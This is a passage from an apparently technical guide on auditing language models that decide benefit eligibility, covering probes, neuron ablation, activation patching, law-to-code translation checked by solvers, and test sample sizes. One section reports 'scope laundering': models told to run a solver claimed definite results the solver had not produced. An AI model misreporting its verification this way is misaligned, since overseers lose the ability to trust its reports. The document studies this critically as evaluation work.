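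To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, the auditor has to intervene by changing the activations and watching the verdict. One way is to remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

h(new) = h − (h · d) × d

Here h · d is the probe's score. For activations h = (2, 1) and direction d = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.0, so the auditor subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and gets (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe can no longer detect anything. If the verdict changes, and removing a random direction of the same size doesn't change it, the model probably used the information that was removed.

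Removing information from a model tests whether its verdict depends on that information. Steering is a weaker test of this, because a strong enough push can change a verdict through a direction that the model doesn't normally rely on. Another LessWrong post, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, argues that the best directions for detecting a feature, steering with it and silencing it often differ, and that only silencing proves that the feature controls the behaviour. This rule is sound when silencing changes the behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is less certain, because the model may hold the same information somewhere the auditor didn't touch.

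### Switching off neurons

A study that tested legal reasoning by intervention shows both how strong such evidence can be and how easily it can mislead. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for the neurons that seven open-weight models need to answer legal questions. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with that activation:

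score = activation × (change in probability per unit of activation)

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.03 scores 0.06, so switching it off should lower the probability by roughly 6 percentage points. The researchers averaged these scores over a set of training questions and picked the 0.5% of neurons with the highest averages. They then set those neurons' activations to zero while the model answered new questions.

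As controls, they switched off the same number of neurons at random and repeated the whole procedure on medicine, mathematics, everyday physical reasoning and translation. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, in which 0.5% of neurons is 8,396.

| Test | Unaltered model | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexEval, Chinese law | 68.4% | 0.1% | 66.5% |
| CaseHOLD, US decisions | 70.8% | 0.2% | 71.0% |
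| LEXam, Swiss law exams | 24.0% | 4.6% | 31.6% |
| MedQA, medicine | 79.4% | 0.5% | 76.9% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 86.4% | 0.2% | 84.7% |

The selected neurons clearly affect the model's performance, but the drop in score is too large to show that they hold legal knowledge. CaseHOLD offers five possible answers, so a model with no legal knowledge would still score about 20% by guessing. A score of 0.2% suggests that the damaged model mostly stopped giving recognisable answers.

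The unaltered models' scores raise a similar doubt. Gemma-3-12B scored 28.5% on LexEval with all its neurons and 51.6% after the researchers switched some off at random. Qwen3-8B's score on LEXam rose from 14.2% to 43.6% after the same change. Switching off random neurons can't add legal knowledge, so the models probably gave more answers in a form that the scoring software accepted. If so, the accuracy figures partly measure format.

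The comparison with other subjects is more informative. In the two Qwen models, switching off the neurons selected for almost any one test ruined performance on nearly all the others, so those neurons weren't specific to law. In GPT-OSS-20B and the two Gemma models, the harm was mostly limited to the test the neurons were selected for. Onami and colleagues then counted the neurons that had been selected for every one of the seven tests. They found none among the 1,305 selected neurons in GPT-OSS-20B, but 2,055 among the 5,570 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they excluded these shared neurons, switching off the rest harmed performance only on the test those neurons were selected for, in every model.

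The neurons selected for the three legal tests also overlapped relatively often, although the tests cover the law of China, the United States and Switzerland. The question format probably doesn't fully explain this, because the medical test is multiple-choice too. The overlap could still come from legal vocabulary rather than legal reasoning. The larger problem for an auditor is that identifying thousands of neurons a model needs for law exams doesn't show how the model treats one exception in one benefits rule.

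### Learned features and circuits

Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, called a feature, and nearly all the f values are zero for any one text. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "person with a disability". Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need labelled cases, so it might reveal an influence that the auditor hadn't thought to look for. Barez and colleagues list problems with the method, including features that never become active, duplicates, single concepts split into several features, and dictionaries that change when researchers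 repeat the training from a different random start. An auditor who finds no feature for "savings above the limit" therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use savings.

Circuit tracing goes further by looking for the path information takes through the model's components from input to answer. Researchers have worked out circuits for narrow tasks such as adding whole numbers, mostly in small models. Onami and colleagues write that very little research of this kind covers reasoning outside mathematics, and their own legal study examines neurons without tracing circuits.

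An auditor could still use activation patching, the main tool of circuit research, on the benefits rule. The auditor runs the model on two versions of a case that differ in one fact, such as whether a household member is disabled. The auditor then reruns the version with a disabled member, replacing some of its activations with those from the other version. If the verdict changes, those activations carried the fact to the verdict. The important step is to predict which verdicts should change. All four households below have a disabled member.

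| Monthly income | Savings | Verdict before patching | Correct verdict if the disability is erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 euros | 14,000 euros | eligible | ineligible |
| 1,800 euros | 5,000 euros | eligible | eligible |
| 2,500 euros | 14,000 euros | ineligible | ineligible |
| 2,500 euros | 5,000 euros | ineligible | ineligible |

Only the first verdict should change, because the exception decides only that case. If the second household also becomes ineligible, either the patch damaged something else or the model gives weight to disability in a case where it is irrelevant under the rule. The auditor can tell these apart by asking the unpatched model about the same household with no disabled member. If the unpatched model also finds that household ineligible, the error is in the model rather than the patch. This design would have exposed the collapse in the neuron study immediately,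 since a model that can no longer answer fails on all four households.

An auditor could check the same verdicts in the last column by editing the text of the case. Patching also shows where the model represents the fact, and the auditor can then examine that location in cases that nobody thought to edit. This matters most when the text is difficult to edit, for example when a long application mentions the disability in a dozen indirect ways.

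### Without the weights

An auditor who uses a model through an online service can't record its activations, fit a probe to them, switch off neurons or patch activations from one run into another. Every experiment described above used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Only the phrase method partly works without access to the model's internals. The auditor can delete phrases from the text instead of replacing their vectors. If the service doesn't report the probability of each verdict, the auditor can estimate it by repeating the run. Separating Model 1 from Model 2 takes four versions of the prompt, or 80 runs at 20 repeats each. Testing every combination of ten phrases with the same number of repeats would take more than 20,000 runs for one household.

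Another option is to read the activations of a substitute model. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) pass a user's question and a model's answer through a second model whose activations are available, and flag the answer if those activations are too far from what is usual for answers that follow the policy. This may catch violations, but it doesn't show how the first model produced its answer, because the activations only reflect how the second model represents the text.

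The provider of a closed model can run the missing experiments itself. An auditor who relies on the provider should choose the households, specify the expected verdicts and ask for the random controls before the provider starts. Otherwise the provider could choose its own test after seeing the activations, when it can almost always find some direction that appears to represent the rule.

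## Checking rules that a model has translated into code or logic

An office that can't examine a model's activations can instead have the model translate the law into code once. People check the code, and ordinary software runs it on every case, so the model doesn't decide any cases itself. The office then gets the consistent verdicts and exact traces of an explicit rule system.

A trace shows only what the code did, though, and the code may differ from the law. Suppose the model overlooks the last sentence of the benefits rule, the exception for disabled members, and writes:

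eligible = I and not S

The program will refuse the household with 14,000 euros in savings and a disabled member. The trace will correctly record that the savings exceed 10,000 euros and that the formula is therefore false. It will not show that the law contains an exception missing from the code.

The auditor therefore has to audit the translation, which, unlike a model's parameters, people can read.

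### Working through the benefits rule

The auditor first links each line of code to the sentence of law it implements, and each sentence of law to a line of code.

| Sentence of the rule | Code |
|---|---|
| The monthly income must be at most 2,000 euros | I |
| Savings above 10,000 euros disqualify the household | not S |
| The savings limit does not apply if a member is disabled | none |

The links have to run in both directions. Tracing the law to the code reveals the missing exception, and tracing the code back to the law would reveal a condition the model had invented. Neither would catch a misplaced bracket, because every sentence of the law still has corresponding code in "(I and not S) or D".

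The auditor then lists every assumption in the code that the law doesn't state, such as how to treat a blank savings box or whether "income" means income after tax. Someone with authority over the benefit should accept or reject each assumption, and the office should record who decided.

Next, the auditor gives the code to a person or model that hasn't seen the law and asks for a plain-language translation. The faulty code would be translated as "A household qualifies if its monthly income is at most 2,000 euros and its savings are at most 10,000 euros." A lawyer who can't read code can compare this with the rule and notice that the exception is missing.

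Tests on cases come after that, and they have to cover every exception. The faulty code differs from the correct rule in only one of the eight combinations:

| Income within the limit | Savings above the limit | Disabled member | Correct rule | Exception dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | eligible | eligible |
| yes | no | yes | eligible | eligible |
| yes | yes | no | ineligible | ineligible |
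| yes | yes | yes | **eligible** | **ineligible** |
| no | either | either | ineligible | ineligible |

A random sample of past applications is a poor way to find that one combination. If 1% of applicants are in this position, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and the faulty code will then score 100%. The auditor should instead write two cases for each exception, one in which it applies and one in which it doesn't, and add cases exactly at each numerical limit.

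A solver can search for the disagreement directly if the auditor has two translations of the same rule:

```
A:  I and (not S or D)
B:  I and not S

Find values of I, S and D for which A and B differ.

Answer:  I = true, S = true, D = true
```

If no household's values make the two translations disagree, the solver proves that they agree on every possible household, which no number of test cases can do. The method also works with amounts. If one translation requires an income of "at most 2,000" and the other an income "below 2,000", the solver returns a household with an income of exactly 2,000 euros. The auditor doesn't have to know in advance which translation is right, because a lawyer can read the rule and decide that one household's case.

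Comparing two translations with a solver won't reveal a mistake that both contain, so the translations should come from different people or different models, each working from the legal text without seeing the other's version.

### Translating into logic and back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) combines back-translation with a solver in one automatic check. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again without seeing the original rule. A solver compares the two pieces of logic. The researchers tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas. They gave the models a fixed vocabulary for each field so that both translations into logic would use the same terms.

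At the first attempt, the two pieces of logic were equivalent for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the field. When they differed, the model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and redid that step and everything after it, up to three times. This raised the rates to between 79% and 86%. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, the rates reached 91% for the traffic rules and 95% for the others.

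These figures measure agreement between the two pieces of logic, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better code. Claude located the fault in the last step in 55% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 60% on the others. Redoing that step changes only the second piece of logic, not the first, which is the one an office would run.

One of the researchers also compared the first translation of 25 rules with the original text, without knowing which had passed the check. Of the 14 that passed, 13 captured the rule fully and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that failed, eight captured it fully and three had minor flaws. A failed check is thus often a false alarm, where the first translation was good and the error came in translating it back. The sample is too small to show that the check finds bad translations. If the four flaws were unrelated to the check's result, at least three would still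 fall among the failures about one time in five.

An automatic comparison of the English texts gives somewhat better support. Compared with rules that passed the check, rules that failed it after repair were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to come back as English text that contradicted the original or was unrelated to it. But about 16% of the rules that passed also came back this way, and the small language model that made the comparison is unreliable on legal text.

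Every repair method failed on the same 26 rules, and exception clauses were one of four recurring causes. The back-translation tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the last step then encoded the opposite of what the law meant. The other three causes were nested conditions, thresholds that depend on another fact, and gaps in the vocabulary.

Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can also miss errors in the first translation, and the benefits rule shows that these errors can be serious. If the first translation is "I and not S", an accurate back-translation won't mention disability, the last step will produce "I and not S" again, and the solver will certify that the two are equivalent. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the returned English with the law itself or get a second translation made directly from the law. The researchers also translated each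 rule in isolation, so an exception in another section of the statute would not have reached the model.

### When the model stands in for the solver

An auditor can lose the benefit of approving a translation if the model, rather than the solver, works out what follows from it. Wang and colleagues studied this in *Know Your Limits* (June 2026), using clauses from real confidentiality agreements in the ContractNLI dataset. The task is to decide whether a clause supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

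They first relabelled part of the dataset under the strict standard that Wang and Gilpin also used, which rules out unstated assumptions. Of the 109 labels that changed, 89 went from a definite answer to "neutral", meaning that the clause neither establishes nor contradicts the statement. For example, one clause let the recipient use information only for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. The statement was that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This doesn't follow from the clause, because the agreement may not state the purpose, though a lawyer might well accept it.

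Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. The researchers then added slightly altered statements that supplied a missing assumption, which brought the set to 610 examples. (The paper gives the number of relabelled examples as 400, but the totals in its table of labels add up to 500.)

Five models translated the clauses and statements into logic, stating any assumptions they needed. The researchers compared the answers the models gave from the English text, the answers they gave by reasoning over the logic they had written, and the answers the Z3 solver produced from that logic.

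| Model | Answers from the English text | Model reasons over the logic | Solver decides | Unusable code after three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The first three columns of figures show accuracy. Answering "neutral" every time would score 48%. The solver scored lower than that with the logic from DeepSeek and Llama, partly because many of their programs didn't run.

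In the middle condition, the researchers told the models to reach their answer by running the solver. The models often reported a definite result, "supported" or "contradicted", when the solver returned "neutral" on the same logic. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because the answer looks like it came from a formal check that never took place. It occurred in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS and 52.5% with Qwen. Qwen's figure falls to 28.6% without the inputs the solver couldn't process. The lower figure is fairer, because those inputs produced no solver result for the model's answer to contradict.

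### Why the higher score did not mean better logic

The model can outscore the solver because it can ignore a fault in the logic. Suppose a translation of the benefits rule drops the disability exception, but the case facts still include "disabled_member = true". The solver will return "ineligible", as the logic implies, and be marked wrong. A model reading the same logic may guess from the name "disabled_member" that the law makes some allowance for disability, and answer "eligible", which is marked correct.

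An office that uses this translation will still refuse every household that needs the exception. The solver's wrong answer is therefore more useful to an auditor than the model's right one, because only the solver's answer reveals the error in the translation.

The errors in the contract study fit this explanation. With all five models, the solver's most common misclassification was to answer "neutral" when the clause supported the statement, as expected if the logic lacked an assumption. A model that reasons informally can add the missing assumption without mentioning it. Any lawyer would accept some of these assumptions, but the contract gives no basis for others.

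A translation can also add rules that are not in the source text. One clause required each party to return materials on request, within a number of days that the contract left blank. The model's logic for this clause added permissions and duties surviving the end of the contract. A solver treats every assumption it is given as true, so the auditor would catch these additions only by using their list of assumptions.

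The comparison between 83.0% and 74.5% needs some caution. At 74.5% accuracy, the solver was wrong in 25.5% of Claude's cases, but the paper's breakdown of those errors by type adds up to only 12.0%. Unusable code can't explain the gap, because Claude produced none. If the breakdown is right, the solver was more accurate than the model. Reasoning over the logic was also more accurate than answering from the English text for only three of the five models. The evidence that models misreport what the logic implies doesn't depend on these accuracy scores, because it comes from comparing the model's answer with the solver's on the same input.

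Wang and colleagues suggest a better use for the solver's "neutral" answers, though they haven't tested it yet. The solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would produce a definite answer, and a lawyer could then accept or reject them. For example, one agreement covers information in whatever form a party discloses it, and the question is whether this includes spoken information. The only missing assumption is that speech is a form of disclosure, which a lawyer can approve in seconds.

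### Calculating tax directly or by running code

Tax law is better for measuring what running code adds, because the answers are amounts of money and the calculations are long. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, used 100 cases with dollar answers from SARA, the dataset of hand-written tax problems. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar.

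The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the model calculated the tax itself. In the second, it wrote a Prolog program covering both the statute and the facts. In the third, it translated only the facts, relied on hand-coded statutes, and received five similar cases with their translations. If a program failed to run properly within ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

| Model | Direct: right / wrong | Model codes law and facts: right / wrong / no answer | People code the law: right / wrong / no answer |
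|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |

When the models had to translate the law into code themselves, only o3 got more cases right than when it answered directly. All four made fewer errors, but GPT-5 did so mostly because it answered fewer cases. It got 53 of the 66 cases it answered right (80%), compared with 76% for its direct answers. For o3, accuracy on the cases it answered improved much more, from 56% to 83%.

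Declining to answer is still useful if a person then handles the case. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the average cost per return by counting overpaid tax in full, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each unanswered case, the average cost of filing a US tax return. The estimated cost was about $299 per return when GPT-5 answered directly, $123 when it coded the law, and $16 when people had coded the law. These estimates depend on a few large mistakes, and the margin of error on the $299 is almost as large as the figure.

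A benefits office shouldn't copy the middle arrangement, because the model translates the statute into code again for every case. Nobody can approve the translation in advance, and two applicants may be judged under different versions of it.

### Changing the numbers in the statute

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on SARA and gave them the hand-coded statutes, so the models had to translate only the facts and the question. All 12 calculated tax amounts more accurately using Prolog than answering directly. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10% to 82%, while GPT-5.1, which scored 82% when answering directly, gained one point.

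SARA has been public since 2020, so the researchers also tested whether the models' direct answers came partly from memory. They changed numbers in the statutes, the cases or both, and made the same changes in the Prolog code. The table shows the results on yes-or-no questions that require a calculation.

| Model and method | Original | New cases | New rules | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
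| GPT-5, through Prolog | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, direct | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, through Prolog | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1, through Prolog | 94% | 96% | 95% | 84% |

In a separate test, the models had to pick out SARA's original wording among close paraphrases. The researchers used the results to estimate contamination, meaning how much of the dataset each model had memorised. The estimate was 90% or more for Gemini 3 Pro and 31–37% for GPT-4.1, whose direct answers didn't get worse when the numbers changed. This is consistent with memory having inflated the other scores, but doesn't prove it. The false statements in the splits with new cases differ from the true tax by only 1–5%, which may also have made those questions harder.

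Accuracy with executed code wasn't stable for every model. o4-mini's accuracy on tax amounts through Prolog fell from 85% to about 69% on the altered versions. The answer key also comes from running the hand-coded Prolog, so any mistake in that code would count against the direct answers. The main result is still good for auditors, because when someone changes a limit in the code, the program applies the new limit, and the remaining errors come from translating the facts.

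### Tax forms translated once

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) did the work closest to what a benefits office would do, in *Law and Order*. They had models translate American tax forms and their official instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines, with one function for each calculated cell on a form. They ran the program on completed returns from a free tax package, OpenTaxSolver, and had the model rewrite any function whose result was wrong. Then they froze the code and tested it on 51 returns that accountants had written for a different collection, TaxCalcBench.

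The table shows the share of returns for the 2025 tax year in which every cell was correct.

| Model | Direct, with web search | Code from one pass | Code after ordinary debugging | Code after cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

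The paper's main comparison is between the 66% that GPT-6 scored by answering directly and the 100% that its repaired code scored. The two figures may not cover exactly the same returns, because the percentages for direct answers fit a total of 50 returns and those for code fit 40, but the gap is too large for this to explain it.

Ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program after seeing how it ran, did as well as the researchers' own method with GPT-6 and better with both Claude models, so the 100% isn't specific to their method. For most models, the gain came from running the code against returns with known answers. Opus 5.5's code from a single pass was less accurate than its direct answers, so an office that installed an unchecked translation might do worse than one that asked the model directly. Debugging can also make code less accurate, as it did on the 2024 forms, where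 GPT-6's code was fully correct after one pass but only 86.3% correct after ordinary debugging.

The code may get some exceptions wrong despite its perfect score on 51 returns. Those returns ran 93% of the cells but only 73% of the branches, the alternative paths the code can take depending on the facts. An error in any of the other branches would not have affected the score. The returns used for repair ran only 44% of the branches.

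Han and colleagues also compared code without relying on test returns. They took 50 cells at random from Opus 5.5's code and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to prove that each was equivalent to the reference version or to find an input on which the two differed. Claude Code proved 43 equivalent and found differences in the other seven, six of which were errors by Opus. In one of these errors, on the Virginia form, the logic followed the law, but the program looked for the spouse's date of birth under a label that was missing its final colon, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older.

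The seventh difference was an error in the reference code, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. An auditor who assumed the human-written code was correct would have marked Opus wrong.

These results probably come from one of the easier kinds of legal translation. Han and colleagues chose forms and instructions because they are more concrete than statutes and leave less to interpret. A ministry with only the text of an act would have to do some of that interpretation before or during the translation.

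### Where direct reasoning wins

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, all 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about the tax statutes more accurately from the English text than through Prolog. The gap was widest on questions that need no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. GPT-5 scored 90% from the English text and 81% through Prolog, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% and 80%.

One likely reason is that the hand-coded statutes recognise facts only in a particular vocabulary. If the model describes a family relationship in terms that the code doesn't use, Prolog can't prove that the relationship exists and treats it as false. A model that reads the English sentence doesn't have this problem. For a similar reason, four of the five models in *Know Your Limits* were more accurate from the English text than the solver was with the logic they wrote.

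Direct reasoning therefore works better when the answer depends on what a description means or when the model isn't good enough at writing code, while executed code works better when the calculation is long and someone has checked the translation. DeonticBench, a benchmark that Dou and colleagues released in 2026, could extend this comparison because, according to Han and colleagues, it evaluates both reasoning about rules and writing executable Prolog.

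A nine-point difference in accuracy also doesn't settle which method an office should use, because a programmer can add a missing term to the code's vocabulary but can't correct an error in a model's direct answer that way.

An office can run both methods and send the case to a caseworker if they disagree. Jurayj and colleagues tried this with the hand-coded statutes. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer both ways in 47 of the 100 cases, and all 47 answers were right. With GPT-5, the two methods agreed in 76 cases, and 71 of those answers were right. Agreement is good evidence but not proof, because the same model reads the facts both times and can misread them in the same way. Even with 47 out of 47 answers right, the true error rate could still be around 6%.

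### Checking a letter against the encoded law

An office with a reliable encoding of its rules can also use that encoding to check the explanations it sends out. Researchers have applied this idea to CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, by checking explanations of benefit decisions against an encoded version of the eligibility law.

The invented benefits rule shows how such a check can work. Suppose a letter reads, "We refused your application because your savings are above 10,000 euros." The auditor turns the stated reason into logic and asks the solver whether a household could fit that description and still be eligible:

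```
Rule:     eligible = I and (not S or D)
Reason:   S = true

Can the household be eligible?

Answer:   yes, if I = true and D = true
```

The reason is true but doesn't justify the refusal by itself. The letter should also say that no member of the household is disabled, so the family knows to contest that fact if it is wrong. If the office's file records a disabled member and an income within the limit, the solver will find that the refusal contradicts the law.

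This check tests only whether the stated reasons would justify the verdict, not whether they produced it. The result also depends on the encoding. If the office used the faulty translation, "I and not S", the solver would find that no household with savings above 10,000 euros can be eligible, and the letter that wrongly refuses the family with a disabled member would pass the check.

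## Combining the evidence and deciding whether the system may be used

The tests in an audit measure different things, so a benefits office's model can be accurate and stable but not apply part of the rule. Averaging the results would hide this. The auditor should set a pass mark for each test before running any, and the office should decide at the same time what it will do if the model misses one. An office that waits for the results may be tempted to lower the marks, especially if it has already paid for the system.

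### An invented audit

The figures in this example are invented. An office receives 50,000 applications a year under the benefits rule, eligible = I and (not S or D), and wants a language model to approve or refuse each one. The prompt contains the whole rule, including section 7(3), which removes the savings limit for households with a disabled member. The auditor keeps the model version fixed, and two lawyers independently decide every test case.

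The auditor first draws 300 past applications at random. The model agrees with the lawyers on 291 of them, or 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.4% to 98.4%. The office required the lower end of the interval to be above 93%, so the model passes. It also passes the wording test. Two runs of the same wording disagree 1% of the time, and two different wordings disagree 2% of the time. The gap is one percentage point, and the office allowed up to three.

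The auditor then writes 40 cases for each branch of the rule, with a pass mark of 36.

| Branch | Share of applicants | Correct verdict | Right in the random sample | Right in the written cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings within the limits | 62% | eligible | 185 of 187 | 40 of 40 |
| Savings too high, no disabled member | 9% | ineligible | 24 of 26 | 37 of 40 |
| Savings too high, disabled member | 1% | eligible | 3 of 3 | 39 of 40 |
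| Income too high, no disabled member | 27% | ineligible | 79 of 82 | 39 of 40 |
| Income too high, disabled member | 1% | ineligible | 0 of 2 | **9 of 40** |

The model handles the disability exception almost perfectly but approves 31 of the 40 households that have a disabled member and an income that is too high. The random sample contained only two such households, and the model got both wrong, but they were two of its nine errors. If the auditor weights the written cases by each branch's share of applicants, overall accuracy is still about 98%, because a fault in 1% of applications can't lower it by more than one percentage point.

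Next, the auditor edits the rule in ways that must reverse the verdict. The last edit tests whether the verdict depends on the section the model cites.

| Edit | Household | Required change | Changed as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit raised to 2,200 euros | income of 2,100 euros, low savings | ineligible to eligible | 38 of 40 |
| Savings limit lowered to 8,000 euros | savings of 9,000 euros, no disabled member | eligible to ineligible | 36 of 40 |
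| Disability exception deleted | savings of 14,000 euros, disabled member | eligible to ineligible | **6 of 40** |
| Section 7(3) lifts the limit for pensioners instead | savings of 14,000 euros, disabled member, no pensioner | eligible to ineligible | **7 of 40** |

A single score of 67% for the first three edits would not describe any of them accurately. Taken separately, the results show that the model uses the income and savings limits in the prompt but largely ignores the text of the exception. It seems to treat having a disabled member as enough for approval, much as the faulty formula "(I and not S) or D" does. The model cites section 7(3) in every answer to the last test, but its verdict rarely depends on the section's text.

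The model therefore passes the accuracy test but fails the dependence test. At the current rate, it would wrongly approve about 390 households a year, some of which might later have to repay the money. If parliament abolished the exception, the model would still approve most of the households that had relied on it.

### How many cases a test needs

If a fault affects a share p of applications, a random sample of n applications contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1%:

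```
sample of 100:   0.99^100  =  0.37
sample of 300:   0.99^300  =  0.05
```

If a fault affects a fraction p of applications, the auditor needs about 3/p cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. That is about 300 cases for a fault affecting one application in 100, and 3,000 for one in 1,000.

Measuring how often the model fails in a rare branch takes far more applications. Only 1% of applicants in the example have both a disabled member and too high an income, so the auditor would need about 4,000 random applications to find 40 of them, and the lawyers would have to decide all 4,000. Writing such cases or searching the archive for them takes much less work. Written cases tend to be tidier than real applications, so the auditor should include some from each source.

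A model that makes no errors in 30 cases could still have a failure rate of 9.5%, because a model with that rate would pass all 30 about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To support a claim that the failure rate in a branch is below 1% by the same standard, the auditor needs about 300 cases from that branch with no errors.

A pass mark of 36 out of 40 is also fairly weak evidence, since a score of 36 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 77%. Good models can fail too: one that is right 95% of the time would miss the mark in about 5% of tests. The example applies the mark nine times, so such a model would fall short at least once about 36% of the time. A score of 35 is therefore a reason to write another 40 cases, but scores of 6, 7 and 9 are too low for bad luck to explain.

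Repeated runs don't increase the number of cases. If the auditor runs 30 cases ten times each, the 300 verdicts show how stable the model is on those 30 cases, but they don't test a branch that those cases leave out.

### When the tests disagree

In the example, the accuracy result is correct for the current rule and the current mix of applicants. The office can't count on either staying the same, so it should use the failed dependence test to decide whether the model may act alone.

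A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In one example from *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset of Indian cases for testing whether models can identify the applicable statute, GPT-4 correctly named section 147 of the Indian Penal Code, on rioting, but supported it with a passage that only describes a fight. A legal expert had marked a different passage, in which the appellant leads a group that assaults and threatens hospital staff. An office might still use such a model to sort files, but it shouldn't copy the model's reasons into a letter.

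Some conflicts in the evidence arise because a test's correct result is unclear. If a model keeps most of its verdicts when the whole rule is missing but follows every small edit to the rule, the auditor should give more weight to the results of the small edits. Those results should also outweigh a probe that finds no sign of the rule's exception in the model's activations. If the internal evidence suggests that the applicant's surname affects the verdict, the auditor can test this with pairs of cases that differ only in the surname.

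Occasionally, the standards conflict. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared models' judgments about allocating public resources with an official scoring system and with caseworkers' decisions, and the models matched neither well. When an official formula and experienced staff would decide differently, the office has to choose one as the standard before the auditor can count errors.

### Choices after a failure

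The office can restrict the system to the cases it handles well, as long as something other than the model identifies those cases. In the example, ordinary software could send every application with the "disabled member" box ticked to a caseworker. The auditor would then need to retest the system on the remaining applications, including ones that mention a disability but leave the box blank.

Another restriction is to forbid automatic refusals. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, proposes letting a system queue cases for human review but not reject anyone by itself. This protects people from wrongful refusals, but it would not prevent wrongful approvals, which are the main fault in the example.

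It is probably best to move the benefits rule into code, since all three of its conditions are precise. The model would then only extract the facts from each application, and the auditor would test how accurately it does that.

Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, describe a similar division of work in health insurance. A model drafts rules from an insurer's policy documents, a rule engine runs them, and human reviewers still make the decision. The passage that governs a treatment can be hard to find. The rule on insulin pumps, for example, may be in a paragraph about medical equipment rather than the one on diabetes education. If no passage scores above a set threshold, the researchers recommend sending the case to a person.

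The office should refuse to deploy the system if it can't separate the cases where the model fails from the rest, or if the provider may change the model without notice and the office can't detect the change. But people make errors too, so the auditor should also measure errors in the current process. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case.

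### Whether reviewers catch wrong answers

Requiring a human decision is the most common response to a failed test, and it works only if the reviewers notice the model's errors. The most relevant experiment is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

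| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 that appeared with a wrong suggestion | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy ones among them | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Hard ones among them | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

The figures are the share of correct answers. With a wrong suggestion, the caseworkers did slightly worse than random guessing among the four or five options. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). Even so, caseworkers with a chatbot were more accurate overall, at 70% compared with 49% for those without one. The chatbot that inspired the study scored 85% on the same questions.

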